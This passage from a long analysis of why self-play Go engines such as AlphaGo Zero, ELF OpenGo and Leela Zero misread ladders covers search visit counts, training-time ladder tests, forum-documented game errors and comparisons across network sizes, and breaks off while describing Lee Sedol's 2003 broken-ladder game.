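All of this gets worse when the ladder isn't on the board yet. Suppose an engine is considering a corner sequence in which White has to decide after ten moves whether to run. The search has 1,600 visits, and at each of the ten steps 70% of the visits that got that far continue along the sequence. About 1,600 × 0.7¹⁰ = 45 visits reach White's decision. With the same policy and values as in the earlier example, the visits work out as follows:

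| Moves before White's decision | Visits that reach it | Visits that try running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 28 |
| 4 | 384 | 13 |
| 10 | 45 | 3 |

Three visits cover only the first three positions of a chase that takes at least 45 visits to resolve. The engine's evaluation of the whole corner sequence therefore depends on the network's initial estimate of the ladder. If that estimate is wrong, Black may start a sequence that fails.

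The search spends more visits on the ladder as the players approach it. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the part of the tree below the move it has just played, so it can reuse the earlier visits. But by the time the search finds the escape, Black may have played several stones in a corner that only made sense if the ladder worked. A reply to MikeKyle, who started *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, made the same point about a policy that treats every ladder as worth searching and leaves the search to evaluate them. That can work for ladders at or near the current position, but ladders deeper in the search remain a problem.

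### When neither player reads the ladder

In zero training, a failed search can make the policy worse. In the example, running was the right move, and the policy gave it a probability of 20%. The search gave it only 28 of 1,600 visits (1.75%), so training teaches the network to run less often. Once the policy gives running about 2%, the next search would give it only two visits.

Self-play results don't necessarily correct ladder misreadings, because both players use the same network. If the network evaluates a broken ladder as working, White leaves the stone to die, and no game shows that it could have escaped. The value output may then be accurate for self-play games but badly wrong against an opponent who runs. If the network evaluates a working ladder as broken, Black never starts it, and the error again goes uncorrected. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, Bill Spight suggested this kind of "mutual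 blindness" as a reason Leela Zero might never learn a ladder, or might take a long time to learn it.

MikeKyle wondered whether such an engine would at least learn to treat ladders as a gamble, avoiding them when ahead and seeking them when behind. The same reply contained the objection that an opponent who can read the ladder won't give the engine an even chance.

During training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the policy at the current position so that the search tries unlikely moves. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, it also chooses moves in proportion to their visits instead of always playing the most-visited one. But Wu observed that noise may not be enough, because a good move can get a bad first evaluation and no further visits. KataGo's training therefore gives each move already tried at the current position at least √(2 · P · n) visits, where P is the move's policy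 probability and n is the number of visits in the search. A move with a probability of 2% in a search of 1,000 visits gets at least about six, which could be enough to find a short tactic but not to read a 46-move ladder.

Self-play could still correct these errors. One participant in MikeKyle's thread suggested that AlphaGo's search may have been deep enough to settle ladders *often enough* for the network to learn from them. If running got 1.75% of the visits, White would run about once in every 57 games that reached the position during those first 30 moves. Each move of the chase would then bring the escape one move closer for both players' searches, until the search reached it. The visits and the result of the game would then both give the network accurate training data about the later part of the chase.

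After that, the search no longer has to reach the end. If the network can recognise a broken ladder 20 moves before White reaches the breaker, the search needs only 25 visits through the running move instead of 45, so the 28 visits in the example would be enough. Learning could work backward along the ladder in this way, with each improvement in the network letting the search handle a slightly longer ladder. This would be slow if every extra step needed extra training, as Facebook AI thought likely for ELF OpenGo.

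## Ladder skill measured during training: AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind and Facebook each reported how ladder skill developed in an engine that learned only from self-play. DeepMind's 2017 paper describes this for AlphaGo Zero in a single sentence. Facebook tested ELF OpenGo on a fixed set of ladder positions throughout training.

### AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late

Silver and colleagues list the parts of Go that AlphaGo Zero discovered for itself, including openings, life and death, ko fights, capturing races, endgame play and territory. They add that ladders "were only understood by AlphaGo Zero much later in training".

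The paper dates much of the program's other progress during the three-day run:

| Hours of training | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
| 3 | Captures stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 10 | Favours a weak move in the corner |
| 19 | Shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 | Outperforms the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 47 | Most often chooses a corner invasion that professionals also play |
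| 70 | Plays balanced games with several battles and a complicated ko fight |

Ladders don't appear on this timeline, and the paper has no ladder test or error rate. Silver and colleagues plotted how often each common corner sequence occurred in self-play as training went on, but published nothing similar for ladders, so "much later" could mean the second day or the last few hours.

The games that DeepMind released don't narrow down much when AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a forum thread about the release, a poster called alphaville quoted DeepMind's explanation of how it chose the games. It divided the three-day run into 20 periods, and the best player from each period played one game against itself. If the periods were equally long, the games are 3.6 hours apart. But a single game may contain no important ladder, and if neither player starts one, the game doesn't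 show whether they read it correctly.

David Silver, the paper's first author, said in an online Q&A that early in training AlphaGo Zero occasionally played ladders out across the whole board, even when it had quite a sophisticated understanding of the rest of the game. Playing a ladder out like this normally means that one of the players has misread it. He said the fully trained program read all meaningful ladders correctly in the games the team had analysed. That is good evidence of improvement, but he didn't say how many games they analysed or what made a ladder meaningful.

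Go players found this order of learning odd because people learn ladders first. Ladders are also too common for a program to miss easily. The Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023) notes that they come up at every stage of the game and illustrates this with professional and strong amateur games. A program that could handle a complicated ko fight seemed certain to know them. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used handcrafted inputs, so AlphaGo Zero was the first that had to learn ladders from the stones alone.

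The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explained the delay by saying that human novices quickly learn to extrapolate a ladder's repeating pattern, while AlphaGo Zero can't extrapolate and tries new moves semi-randomly. That may be right, but the program could also have learned ladders late because its opponent in self-play rarely exploited its ladder mistakes, or because its search seldom reached the end of a ladder.

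### ELF OpenGo's ladder test

Tian and colleagues studied the delay more closely. Their main network had 20 blocks and 256 channels, like AlphaGo Zero's smaller network. They trained it for 16 days on 1.5 million minibatches, each with 2,048 positions from recent games. During that time, the program played about 20 million games against itself, four times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

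The *learning rate*, which sets how much each minibatch changes the network, started at 0.01. Tian and colleagues cut it to 0.001 after 500,000 minibatches and to 0.0001 after a million.

The ladder positions came from games that the prototype, an earlier ELF OpenGo model, had played on the public Computer Go Server. Tian and colleagues collected 100 games that contained ladders and took the decisive position from each. Adding every rotation and reflection gave them 800 positions. Facebook's *ELF* (2018), the project's code page, offers the collection to other researchers and describes it as containing just over 100 scenarios.

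"ELF OpenGo: An Analysis and Open Reimplementation of AlphaZero" reports how often the new network, as it trained, chose a mistake that left it vulnerable in these ladder positions, using 1,600 visits per move and then 6,400. In its illustrated example, ELF OpenGo plays Black and starts a ladder it expects to gain from, but the ladder is broken and White escapes.

Tian and colleagues published the mistake rates as two curves on a scale from 0 to 0.6, without giving any of the values in the text. They describe large fluctuations and a pattern tied to the learning rate:

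| Minibatches | Learning rate | Ladder play | Other progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500,000 | 0.01 | Generally improves | Agreement with professionals' moves levels off at about 46% by minibatch 125,000 |
| 500,000–1 million | 0.001 | Gets worse after the cut, then recovers | Draws level with the prototype by the end |
| 1–1.5 million | 0.0001 | Gets worse after the cut, then recovers, but mistakes remain | Wins 60% of games against the prototype by the end |

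Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally reduced the ladder mistakes but didn't eliminate them. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of visits adds about 200 Elo points, so this fourfold increase was worth roughly 400.

The setback after each cut is surprising because a lower learning rate normally lets a network settle and become more accurate. Tian and colleagues don't explain it. One possible cause is a change in the training data. The network learned only from the latest 500,000 games, and the program played about 13 new games per minibatch, so the training games were completely replaced roughly every 38,000 minibatches. Once both players begin avoiding ladders, the training games soon include few examples of misread ladders and their consequences. The network could then lose some of its skill until mistakes reappear in the games.

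Tian and colleagues also tried an even lower learning rate, 0.00001, which brought almost no improvement and made training unstable. They suspect a related problem, that the games lacked variety because nearly identical networks were playing them. They didn't investigate whether something like this also caused the ladder setbacks. Other researchers could do so by counting the ladders in the self-play games and comparing that number with the mistake rate over time, since Facebook AI released the games and 1,500 intermediate versions of the network.

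AlphaGo Zero's three-day run also included two learning-rate cuts, after 400,000 and 600,000 of its 700,000 minibatches. Similar setbacks could have delayed its ladder learning, but the paper includes no ladder test, so we can't tell.

### Twenty wins despite ladder errors

In 2018 the prototype played five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world, and won all 20. The professionals had no time limit, and Facebook paid them extra for a win. ELF OpenGo took about 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 visits. According to PyTorch's *Releases*, the project's download page, a weaker version with 20,000 visits per move played the first two games. The prototype also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source engine, by 980 games to 18.

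Tian and colleagues plotted ELF OpenGo's own evaluation over eight of its games against professionals. The evaluation sometimes dropped suddenly, which they take as a sign of various weaknesses, such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage from these mistakes but couldn't keep it for the rest of the game.

A sudden drop means that the search has just found something it had missed, as happens when play gets close enough to a ladder's escape for the search to reach it. The engine was using 80,000 visits, 50 times as many as in the 1,600-visit ladder test. In the earlier example of a broken ladder, the running move would get about 200 of those visits, compared with 28 in the test. That is more than enough to follow a 46-move ladder, provided the values along the way don't lead the search to other moves. The ladders that ELF OpenGo still misread were therefore probably ones that began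 several moves ahead, or ones where the network gave the right move a very low probability.

Go players found a ladder error in one of the published games. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum thread from February 2019, Uberdude described loading ELF networks into Leela Zero and testing them on the fourth game. An earlier network's preferred move was to run, even though the ladder worked. The retrained network mostly avoided this after a few thousand visits, but its search briefly considered running, and Uberdude thought it might still run at around 1,600 visits. This is only one position, but the result is consistent with the ladder test, where training and extra search improved the network without making it reliable.

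The 20–0 record is compatible with quite a few ladder errors. The engine may lose its lead through a mistake in one part of the board, but the professional then has to outplay it for the rest of the game. The record measures overall playing strength, and even a serious weakness may not change the result if the engine is much stronger everywhere else.

The drops in evaluation can't be used to calculate a ladder error rate either. Tian and colleagues don't say how many drops involved ladders, and other tactics can also cause them. If the engine and its opponent both misread a ladder and neither plays it, the evaluation may not change.

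### How far to trust the ladder test

Tian and colleagues chose games that contained ladders and describe the collection as difficult, so the engine's mistake rate on these positions should be much higher than its rate in ordinary play. For example, if one game in ten had a decisive ladder and the engine misplayed 30% of those, ladder errors would affect only 3% of games. This selection may partly explain why Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero is so much more favorable, since he was describing ladders that came up in the program's games.

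The test is also biased in the other direction, because all the positions come from games that the prototype played. They show whether the new network shares the prototype's weaknesses, but the test could miss ladder weaknesses that only the new network has.

The paper also doesn't say how many of the ladders work, or how often the engine is the attacker. *How LZ reads out ladders* tested a working and a broken version of a ladder, each from both players' perspectives. This is more informative, because an engine that treats every ladder as working gets half of these wrong. If most of Facebook's positions resemble its published example, where the engine wrongly starts a broken ladder, a network could score well just by starting fewer ladders. Some of the fluctuations could then reflect changes in how often the network started ladders rather than how well it read them.

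The eight versions of each position also make the test look more precise than it is. If the mistake rate were 30%, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points with 800 independent positions and about 9 with 100. The real margin is probably in between, because a network may answer differently when the board is turned but often makes the same mistake in every orientation. This matters less for comparisons between stages of training, since the network faced the same positions each time.

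The search adds its own randomness. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, rotates or reflects each position at random before the network evaluates it. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude reran an ELF network on one position from a professional game, with 80,000 visits each time. All six reruns chose the move that ELF OpenGo had played in the game, although the original review had preferred a different one. In one rerun, that move took the lead only after about 35,000 visits. The position wasn't a ladder, but a ladder test that runs one search per position would have the same problem, especially at 1,600 visits. Running several searches per position would show how much of the fluctuation is due to chance.

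Tian and colleagues also measured ladder skill in only one training run. The two setbacks after learning-rate cuts both happened in that run, and there was no comparison run with a constant rate. They did shorter runs with different search settings, but judged those by games won against the prototype and didn't report ladder results.

A single run also can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data. The remaining mistakes could come from the convolutional architecture or from the training games, in which both players misread ladders in the same way. To separate these effects, researchers could train a different architecture on the same 20 million games, and train the same convolutional network on games with many more decisive ladders.

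### Does the network memorise ladders?

Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorises specific situations. Facebook AI goes further in its announcement of the retrained model, saying that each extra length of ladder probably requires extra training because the network doesn't learn a pattern it can apply to unseen situations. These claims are different, because a network might have to learn ten-step ladders separately from nine-step ones but then read ten-step ladders correctly in any corner and with any stones around them.

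The ladder test is evidence against literal memorisation. The new network generally got better at the test positions while the learning rate was constant, even though they came from the prototype's games on a public server and not from its own self-play. It must have learned something that carries over to new positions. It could still be relying on familiar shapes, such as a common corner sequence with a ladder breaker in the usual place. If so, it should do much worse when the same ladder starts from an unusual shape.

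The paper doesn't report results by ladder length, so it can't support the claim about extra training for each length. Results from lightvector's small networks don't settle the question either. Those networks learned to read ladders almost as far as their convolutions could reach, which shows that convolution can handle many lengths when trained on ladder labels, but they might have learned each length separately.

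Testing the claim would take a more controlled set of ladders:

1. Generate ladders between 3 and 15 diagonal points long, in all four directions and with varied surroundings.
2. Make two versions of each, one with a breaker on the path and one with the same stone just outside it. A simple ladder-reading program can check the answers.
3. Give them to the network without search, at many stages of training, and plot its accuracy separately for each length.

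If the network learns one length at a time, accuracy should rise for short ladders first and then for longer ones, whereas learning a general rule should raise accuracy for many lengths at about the same time. But seeing short ladders improve first wouldn't prove Facebook AI's claim, because long ladders may also be rarer in the training games and harder for the search to resolve.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by training a network on ladders of up to 7 points and of 11 or more, then testing it on ladders of 8 to 10. If it read the missing lengths as well as the others, it wouldn't need separate training for each length. If it succeeded at 7 and 11 points but failed in between, that would strongly support the claim. This test would be difficult in self-play, where the network creates its own examples, but straightforward with a fixed set of labelled positions. A 20-block network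 has enough reach for all these lengths, so distance couldn't explain a failure in the middle of the range. Training an attention network on the same positions would then show whether the failure is specific to convolution.

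## Ladder failures in play: Leela Zero and other engines

Leela Zero's ladder errors are unusually well documented because volunteers followed its training, played it on public servers and posted its mistakes on Go forums. The project numbered its networks in order, with LZ-45 among the early ones and LZ-258 among the late ones, so players could test the same position on networks of different ages and sizes.

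### The first small networks

In early January 2018 the network had only 5 residual blocks and 64 channels. Posters in *Leela Zero Stuck* worked out that its convolutions reached 11 points, one too few to connect a breaker at (16,16) with a ladder move at (4,5). When asked whether the network's range was only five stones, Pascutto replied that it extended much further. The output layers span the whole board, so in principle a point near the centre could combine signals from the ladder and the breaker, and the output layer could pass the result to the corner. lightvector didn't expect that layer to do much with ladders.

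On 3 January a poster, Aram, pointed to a test game between two networks in which one seemed to play a ladder breaker against a long ladder. A 5-dan player answered that the stone didn't break the ladder. Uberdude thought the networks had learned what a breaker looks like, a stone placed against the enemy on the ladder's diagonal, without reading whether it works. Another poster, moha, noted that the ladder was only about eight points long and so within the network's reach, but that the effects of the supposed breaker probably extended further.

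Six days later Uberdude posted a game from the Online Go Server (OGS) in which Leela Zero had ladder trouble against a human. In the later part of *Leela Zero Stuck*, Uberdude put the engine at about 1 dan at that stage, the level of a good club player. By 26 January the project had moved on to a network with 6 blocks and 128 channels. The ladder problem became more puzzling as the engine improved. In March it beat the professional Hajin Lee, using about ten seconds per move on four graphics cards. Bonobo (2018) announced the game in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS*, where other players discussed it.

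### Swings between chasing and avoiding ladders

Early networks seem to have alternated between favoring ladders and avoiding them. Aram said the best network of early January 2018 strongly favored ladders. In MikeKyle's thread on ladder blindness, moha recalled a time when the preference oscillated, probably depending on whether a network's training games contained more ladder wins or more ladder losses.

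moha also blamed the way the project tested new networks. Each candidate played a match against the current best network, with the games spread over volunteers' computers, and the project abandoned the match if early results strongly favoured one side. A ladder that decides the game in the opening makes for a short game, and short games finish first.

Suppose a ladder ends a quarter of the games early, and the candidate wins 30% of those and 60% of the rest. It would win 52.5% of a full match. But if the first 40 results all come from short games, the score is about 12 to 28, and the match may stop there. Conversely, a weaker candidate that does well in the short games could look better than it is.

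This could also explain why the preference kept reversing. If the current network chases every ladder, a candidate that runs whenever it is chased will win quickly on boards where the ladder is broken. Once that candidate becomes the best network, a new candidate that chases can win quickly on boards where the ladder works. moha gave no match records, so the only evidence for the swings is players' recollections, and the proposed cause is a reasonable guess.

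### Why the project didn't add ladder code

The obvious fix was to have ordinary code read the ladders, as the original AlphaGo did. In MikeKyle's thread, John Fairbairn suggested checking the six diagonals of the ladder's path for stones, much as people do. The program would need this check only when a stone was in atari, so it shouldn't slow the engine much. Tryss objected that the search would have to run the check at every atari it considered, and that the engine might not play any better given the same thinking time. Bill Spight asked why anyone should bother while programs were improving so quickly without such code.

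The bigger obstacle was the project's purpose. Its description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, calls it a Go engine with no human-provided knowledge, modelled after the AlphaGo Zero paper. A player called dfan explained that DeepMind had removed the ladder inputs to show that a program could reach the top without handcrafted help, and that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo left them out partly to confirm that others could repeat the result. dfan expected ladder inputs to make both engines stronger. But with ladder code, Leela Zero would no longer have tested whether DeepMind's method worked.

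Players kept raising the problem. A user in OGS's *Leela Zero progress thread* wrote that ladders still sometimes caused trouble, even for 40-block networks, and joked about renaming the project Leela One and teaching it ladders. Another replied that the weakness was a design choice and that nothing technical prevented a "Leela-Almost-Zero". The project page for SAI, a related engine, lists hardcoded ladder inputs among the engine's differences from Leela Zero, as an option to make play more reliable.

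### The same mistake three times

In November 2018 a British 4-dan amateur played Leela Zero's moves by hand on Fox, a Chinese Go server (Uberdude 2018, *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*). The engine used LZ-157, a 15-block network, with about 5,000 visits per move on a mid-range graphics card. It won its first 48 games, against opponents ranked from 3 to 7 dan.

In one of those wins, against a 7-dan, LZ-157 started a broken ladder with an atari in a standard corner sequence, after searching the move for 15,000 visits. When the opponent ran, the search still favored chasing at first, but it quickly found that the chase failed, and Leela Zero ended up with a bad local result. Its evaluation showed it losing for the first time in the series, although it was winning again a dozen moves later.

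LZ-157 repeated the mistake in the same corner sequence against an 8-dan later that day, and this time it lost. Uberdude also contributed to the loss with a misclick that lowered its win probability by about 10 percentage points. In the next game with this error, against another 8-dan, Leela Zero recovered quickly and won easily.

Uberdude had seen the same atari in Leela Zero's training games, where it went unpunished, as expected if both sides had the same blind spot. Even with around 20,000 visits, the search didn't predict that Black would run. A poster in *Leela Zero Stuck* had suggested in January that such a habit could start because running from a ladder that works is a much worse mistake than chasing one that fails. A network should therefore first learn to treat unclear ladders as working.

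Uberdude also timed two networks on the position before the mistake, where White has to choose between a cut that needs the ladder and a safe move in the corner:

| Network | Time | Visits to the cut | Visits to the corner move |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ-157, 15 blocks | 2 minutes | 2,400 | 602 |
| LZ-188, 40 blocks | 1.5 minutes | 236 | 265 |

The larger network switched to the right move after about 500 visits on the two candidates, while the smaller one still chose the cut after 3,000. LZ-188 also needed some search. A player in the thread recalled that the early 40-block networks made the same mistake as LZ-157.

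### How often did it happen?

The log includes a second ladder error from the first 48 games, which only made a winning position somewhat less favorable. Uberdude described fourteen later games, some of them played with ELF networks. Only one of these includes a suspected ladder misreading by the engine, which Uberdude qualified with "probably" and a question mark.

These counts don't give a reliable error rate. Uberdude gave the engine extra time whenever a ladder blunder looked likely, which would hide some errors. Most of the opponents also weren't trying to set up ladders, whereas someone who knew the weakness could aim for the corner sequence that LZ-157 misplayed. One participant in MikeKyle's thread thought it was very easy to lead Leela Zero into a ladder this way.

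Many ladder errors happen without a ladder being played, so counting failed ladders in game records would miss them. In MikeKyle's thread, Mike Novack pointed out that ladders affect games between strong players even when nobody plays one, because a possible ladder changes which local moves are good. Uberdude described an error of this kind in a later game against the professional Zhao Yifei. LZ-198 wouldn't start a broken ladder, but its search assumed that the opponent would use a move to prevent it, which made a bad forcing move look good.

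Game reports can establish that an engine makes a certain mistake, and repeated reports from the same corner sequence show that the mistake isn't random. Measuring how often it happens would require running a ladder-reading program over a large, unselected set of games and checking the engine's analysis as well as its moves.

### A broken ladder in a 40-block network's game

The best-documented position comes from a later fast game by LZ-195, a 40-block network. In February 2020 xela, in *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude*, posted the whole board and Uberdude's original comment on it. Leela Zero is White (O) and it is White's turn. This is the part of the board that the ladder crosses:

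```
11   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  X  X
10   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  O  X
 9   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  O
 8   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O
 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O
 4   O  .  .  .  .  O  .  .  .  .  O
 3   O  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O
 2   X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
     6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
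```

Black's stone at (14,10) has two liberties. White can put it in atari at (13,10), and the chase then runs down and to the left. Black's stone at (7,3) is on that diagonal, seven points away. The running stones connect to it on move 26 and soon escape.

LZ-195 played the atari, although the ladder breaker was well within the network's reach. It had about 3,000 visits per move, and Uberdude found that it needed 11,000 to detect that the ladder was broken. Nobody recorded its evaluation move by move, but its next move shows that the misreading was brief. When Black ran to (14,9), White gave up the ladder and connected its stones on the right side at (16,7).

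xela then analysed the alternatives with a 20-block KataGo network and at least 20,000 visits for each:

| White's plan | KataGo's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Play the broken ladder to the end | Black 92% to win, 7.6 points ahead |
| Atari, then give up when Black runs (the game) | Black 69%, 3.1 points ahead |
| Extend quietly to (13,11) | Black 60%, 1.7 points ahead |
| Cut at (7,2) first | Black 53%, 0.6 points ahead |
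| Atari, and Black gives up the stone by playing (14,12) | White 64%, 1.3 points ahead |
| Atari, Black runs, one more atari, then cut at (7,2) | White 96%, 7.7 points ahead |

The cut at (7,2) takes a liberty from the breaker, so connecting to it no longer saves the running stones. If White first plays a couple of steps of the ladder, Black has more to lose when White cuts. So the atari that everyone had taken for a blunder was good with the right follow-up, and Leela Zero's mistake was to give up afterwards. Uberdude remarked that an expert who sees the cut in advance and an engine that misreads the ladder would play the same first move.

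A later 40-block network, LZ-258, did little better in xela's analysis. It expected Black to give up the stone, and if Black ran instead, its first choice was also to connect at (16,7). It found the cut after about 10,000 visits. The position shows that game records can mislead about where an engine went wrong, because the engine did misread a broken ladder, but the move that exposed the misreading wasn't the one that lost points.

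### One ladder, seven networks

In March 2020 xela ran the most systematic test of Leela Zero's ladder reading, in *How LZ reads out ladders*. The test used one corner shape in the lower left, with a Black stone at (6,4) that White can put in atari at (7,4). The chase runs to the upper right. By changing the stones in the other corners, xela made one board where the ladder works and one where it is broken, then tested each from both sides:

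- **1A:** The ladder works and White is to play. White must start it.
- **1B:** White has started the working ladder. Black should play elsewhere.
- **2A:** The ladder is broken and White is to play. The atari is a mistake, and (8,3) is probably best.
- **2B:** White has started the broken ladder. Black must run.

Seven networks played all four positions, which makes 28 tests, with 2,000 visits each. For White's two positions, the results were:

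| Network | Blocks | Policy for the atari, ladder works | Policy for the atari, ladder broken | Visits to the atari, ladder broken | Choice when it works | Choice when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ-45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| LZ-57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | atari | (3,3) |
| LZ-91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | atari | (3,6) |
| LZ-116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | atari | atari |
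| LZ-157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | atari | atari |
| LZ-173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | atari | atari |
| LZ-258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | atari | (8,3) |

In networks of up to 20 blocks, the policy gives the atari almost the same probability on both boards. It responds to the shape that calls for an atari, but whether the ladder works makes practically no difference. Only LZ-258's policy distinguishes between the two boards.

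The networks with 5 and 6 blocks had to rely on search. LZ-57 followed the broken ladder to its end and switched to another move after a little over 500 visits. LZ-45 also avoided the broken ladder, but this isn't evidence that it read the ladder correctly, because it chose (3,3) on both boards. On the board where the ladder works, its search kept exploring ataris from the wrong side. When xela ran it for a million visits, it still gave 967,909 of them to (3,3) and only 13,831 to the correct atari.

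The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks did worse on the broken ladder than the smaller LZ-57. They read a few steps, got a confident evaluation and stopped. LZ-116, the 10-block network that stopped halfway through the chase, gave Black's running move a probability of 6% and only 34 visits. xela's explanation is that these policies were sharp enough to discard unpromising moves quickly but not good enough to detect the breaker. LZ-57 had a vaguer policy and kept reading. xela's summary also lists a blind spot in 2B for the same three networks, but without visit counts.

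The same habit looks like skill when the ladder works. In 1B, where Black shouldn't run, LZ-116 used 64 visits to read the entire ladder before rejecting the move. LZ-157 needed only 14 and LZ-173 needed 29, because they evaluated the chase as lost after a few steps. LZ-258 used no visits on running. A test with only working ladders would have shown steady progress from 10 blocks upward.

Small networks could be wrong until the very end of a ladder. When LZ-91 read the working ladder to within one move of capture, its network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After White's next move, its evaluation jumped to 100% for White.

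xela noticed another effect of self-play in these searches. Some networks gave Black's first running move a very low probability, but once Black had run, they made continuing to run the top choice. A strong network rarely runs from a ladder that works, so in its training games a player who has started running usually has a good reason to continue. That makes the middle of a ladder an unreliable place to stop, since the network's expectations there come from games in which the players had mostly chosen correctly at the start.

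### Did a bigger network solve the problem?

xela asked whether moving to a larger network might be all it took. The result for LZ-258 is striking, but all 28 tests use a single ladder shape running in a single direction, and each size above 5 blocks is represented by one network. LZ-258 had also trained for much longer than the others, so its size isn't the only thing that could have made the difference.

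The two boards also differ by more than a single breaker, since White holds the upper right corner on the first and Black holds it on the second. Uberdude suspected that LZ-258 might have learned only that a ladder toward a Black corner is good for Black, and proposed moving the Black stones one point at a time until they stopped breaking the ladder. A network that reads the ladder should change its answer exactly when they stop breaking it. xela liked the idea, but the thread ended on 5 March without the test.

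Dave Sigaty, who posts as ez4u, had already tried something close to it with LZ-266, a newer network in the same 40-block series. On the board where the ladder works, LZ-266 immediately chose the atari, and in 100,000 visits it never tested running for Black. Sigaty then added a lone Black stone at (15,15), on the ladder's path but in front of White's corner. White now had to deal with the threatened escape. LZ-266 preferred a local reply that left the ladder broken, and even a very long search barely tested the escape. One would expect this from a network that has learned which corners make ladders work and doesn't check for a single stone on the path. But Sigaty tested a different network than xela did, and again only one position.

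Networks of the same size also differed. The early 40-block networks made LZ-157's mistake in the corner sequence, and later ones mostly didn't. Then LZ-195 misread the seven-point ladder, and Uberdude judged LZ-198 worse at ladders than older 40-block networks. They all have the same reach, so training must account for much of this variation. The larger size seems to have improved the first guess about common ladders without making it dependable.

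### Similar errors in other engines

Uberdude and moha both thought that Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working, so it started broken ones, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as broken, so it left stones where a ladder could capture them. The ELF network that favored running from a working ladder in *Elf OpenGo paper released* fits this description. But when Uberdude gave two ELF networks the corner sequence that LZ-157 kept misplaying, both initially favored starting the broken ladder before their search corrected them. ELF also starts a broken ladder in Tian and colleagues' own example. If ELF does have the opposite bias, it is only a tendency, and it more likely comes from the engines' training games than from their very similar convolutional designs.

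KataGo, which receives ladder information as an input, handled Sigaty's added breaker far better. A 15-block network found the problem within 252 visits, and three visits to the losing reply were enough to show the escape. In the LZ-195 position, though, a 20-block KataGo network gave the cut at (7,2) a probability below 0.1%. Even with two steps of the ladder played, it didn't begin to examine the cut until about 15,000 visits.

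In a famous game that poses a similar difficulty, Lee Sedol deliberately chased a broken ladder across the board because the forcing moves gained more elsewhere than he lost by letting the stones escape. A user in OGS's *A very simple game* ran the game through Leela and KataGo to see when their evaluations would reflect this, and found a clear point where each changed abruptly.

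## Other long-distance errors shown by single positions

Distant stones also decide the result in tactics other than ladders. Neural engines have miscounted the liberties of large groups, overlooked broken ladders that were worth chasing, and failed at a famous problem whose fights cover the whole board. Most of the evidence comes from single positions, and distance is only part of the difficulty in each.

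### Large groups in atari

Leela Zero sometimes failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. A beginner can check for atari by counting liberties and stopping at two. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu points to issue 877 on Leela Zero's code page, which records positions where the engine made these errors.

Suppose a group runs along the third line from (3,3) to (17,3), turns, and comes back along the fifth line to (3,5). It has 31 stones, and its two ends are only two lines apart. But a convolutional network can link a liberty at one end to the stones at the other only by passing information along the chain, which takes nearly 30 convolutions. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has only about ten more convolutions than that.

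The network also has to count each of a group's liberties only once. One empty point can touch two or three stones of the same group, so adding up each stone's liberties would count some of them more than once.

Wu doubts that networks learn a general counting procedure. They seem to learn layers of heuristics that can fail in rare cases, because training doesn't force them to get those cases right. Strong players don't rely on the literal number of liberties either. Wu gives the example of a group with two liberties, one of them an eye. The opponent can't safely fill the other liberty without first making a connecting move, so capturing the group takes three moves, and a strong player treats it as having three liberties. This number is more useful for a network to estimate than the literal count, but the estimate may be unreliable for a huge group.

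The idea that depth limits the reading of large groups is older than Leela Zero. According to a post in *Leela Zero Stuck*, people suggested it when the programs Zen and Crazy Stone added neural networks and struggled to judge whether large groups were alive.

Unlike ladders, these errors involve almost no calculation, since the capture is only a move or two away. A search can still miss it if the policy gives the capturing move too low a probability. Uberdude remarked that even after more than 100 visits, Leela Zero could miss an atari that a near-beginner would usually see.

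Posting as lightvector (2019) in *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu reported that giving the network liberty counts as an input entirely removed its blind spots for shortages of liberties, as far as Wu could tell. Bill Spight asked whether the same input improved ladders, but it didn't, at least not significantly. Networks already count the liberties of small groups well, and all the groups involved in a ladder are small before anyone has played it out. The networks miss that a stone far away across empty points could matter at all.

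So miscounted liberties don't explain the ladder errors. It is less clear that distance explains the miscounting, because supplying the count removes both the need to carry information along the chain and the need to have seen similar groups in training. Pippen had asked in the same thread about a move that Leela Zero rated at over 80% but did not prefer, and moha suspected a different cause, a specific defect in how the project had trained its networks on ataris and legal moves.

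### Lee Sedol's broken ladder

Lee Sedol played his famous broken-ladder game as Black against Hong Chang-sik in the third KAT Cup on 23 April 2003. The game archive Go4Go lists it with 42,165 views, two and a half times as many as the next game.

1. **Moves 67–72.** Black plays (4,12), which puts the White stone at (4,13) in atari. White runs, and the chase heads down and to the right, toward a ladder breaker at (11,7).
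2. **Moves 73–74.** With four White stones in the ladder, Black leaves it and plays (12,7), right beside the breaker. This threatens four White stones at (13,7), (13,6), (14,6) and (15,6), which cut off eight Black stones in the lower right corner. White defends at (13,8).
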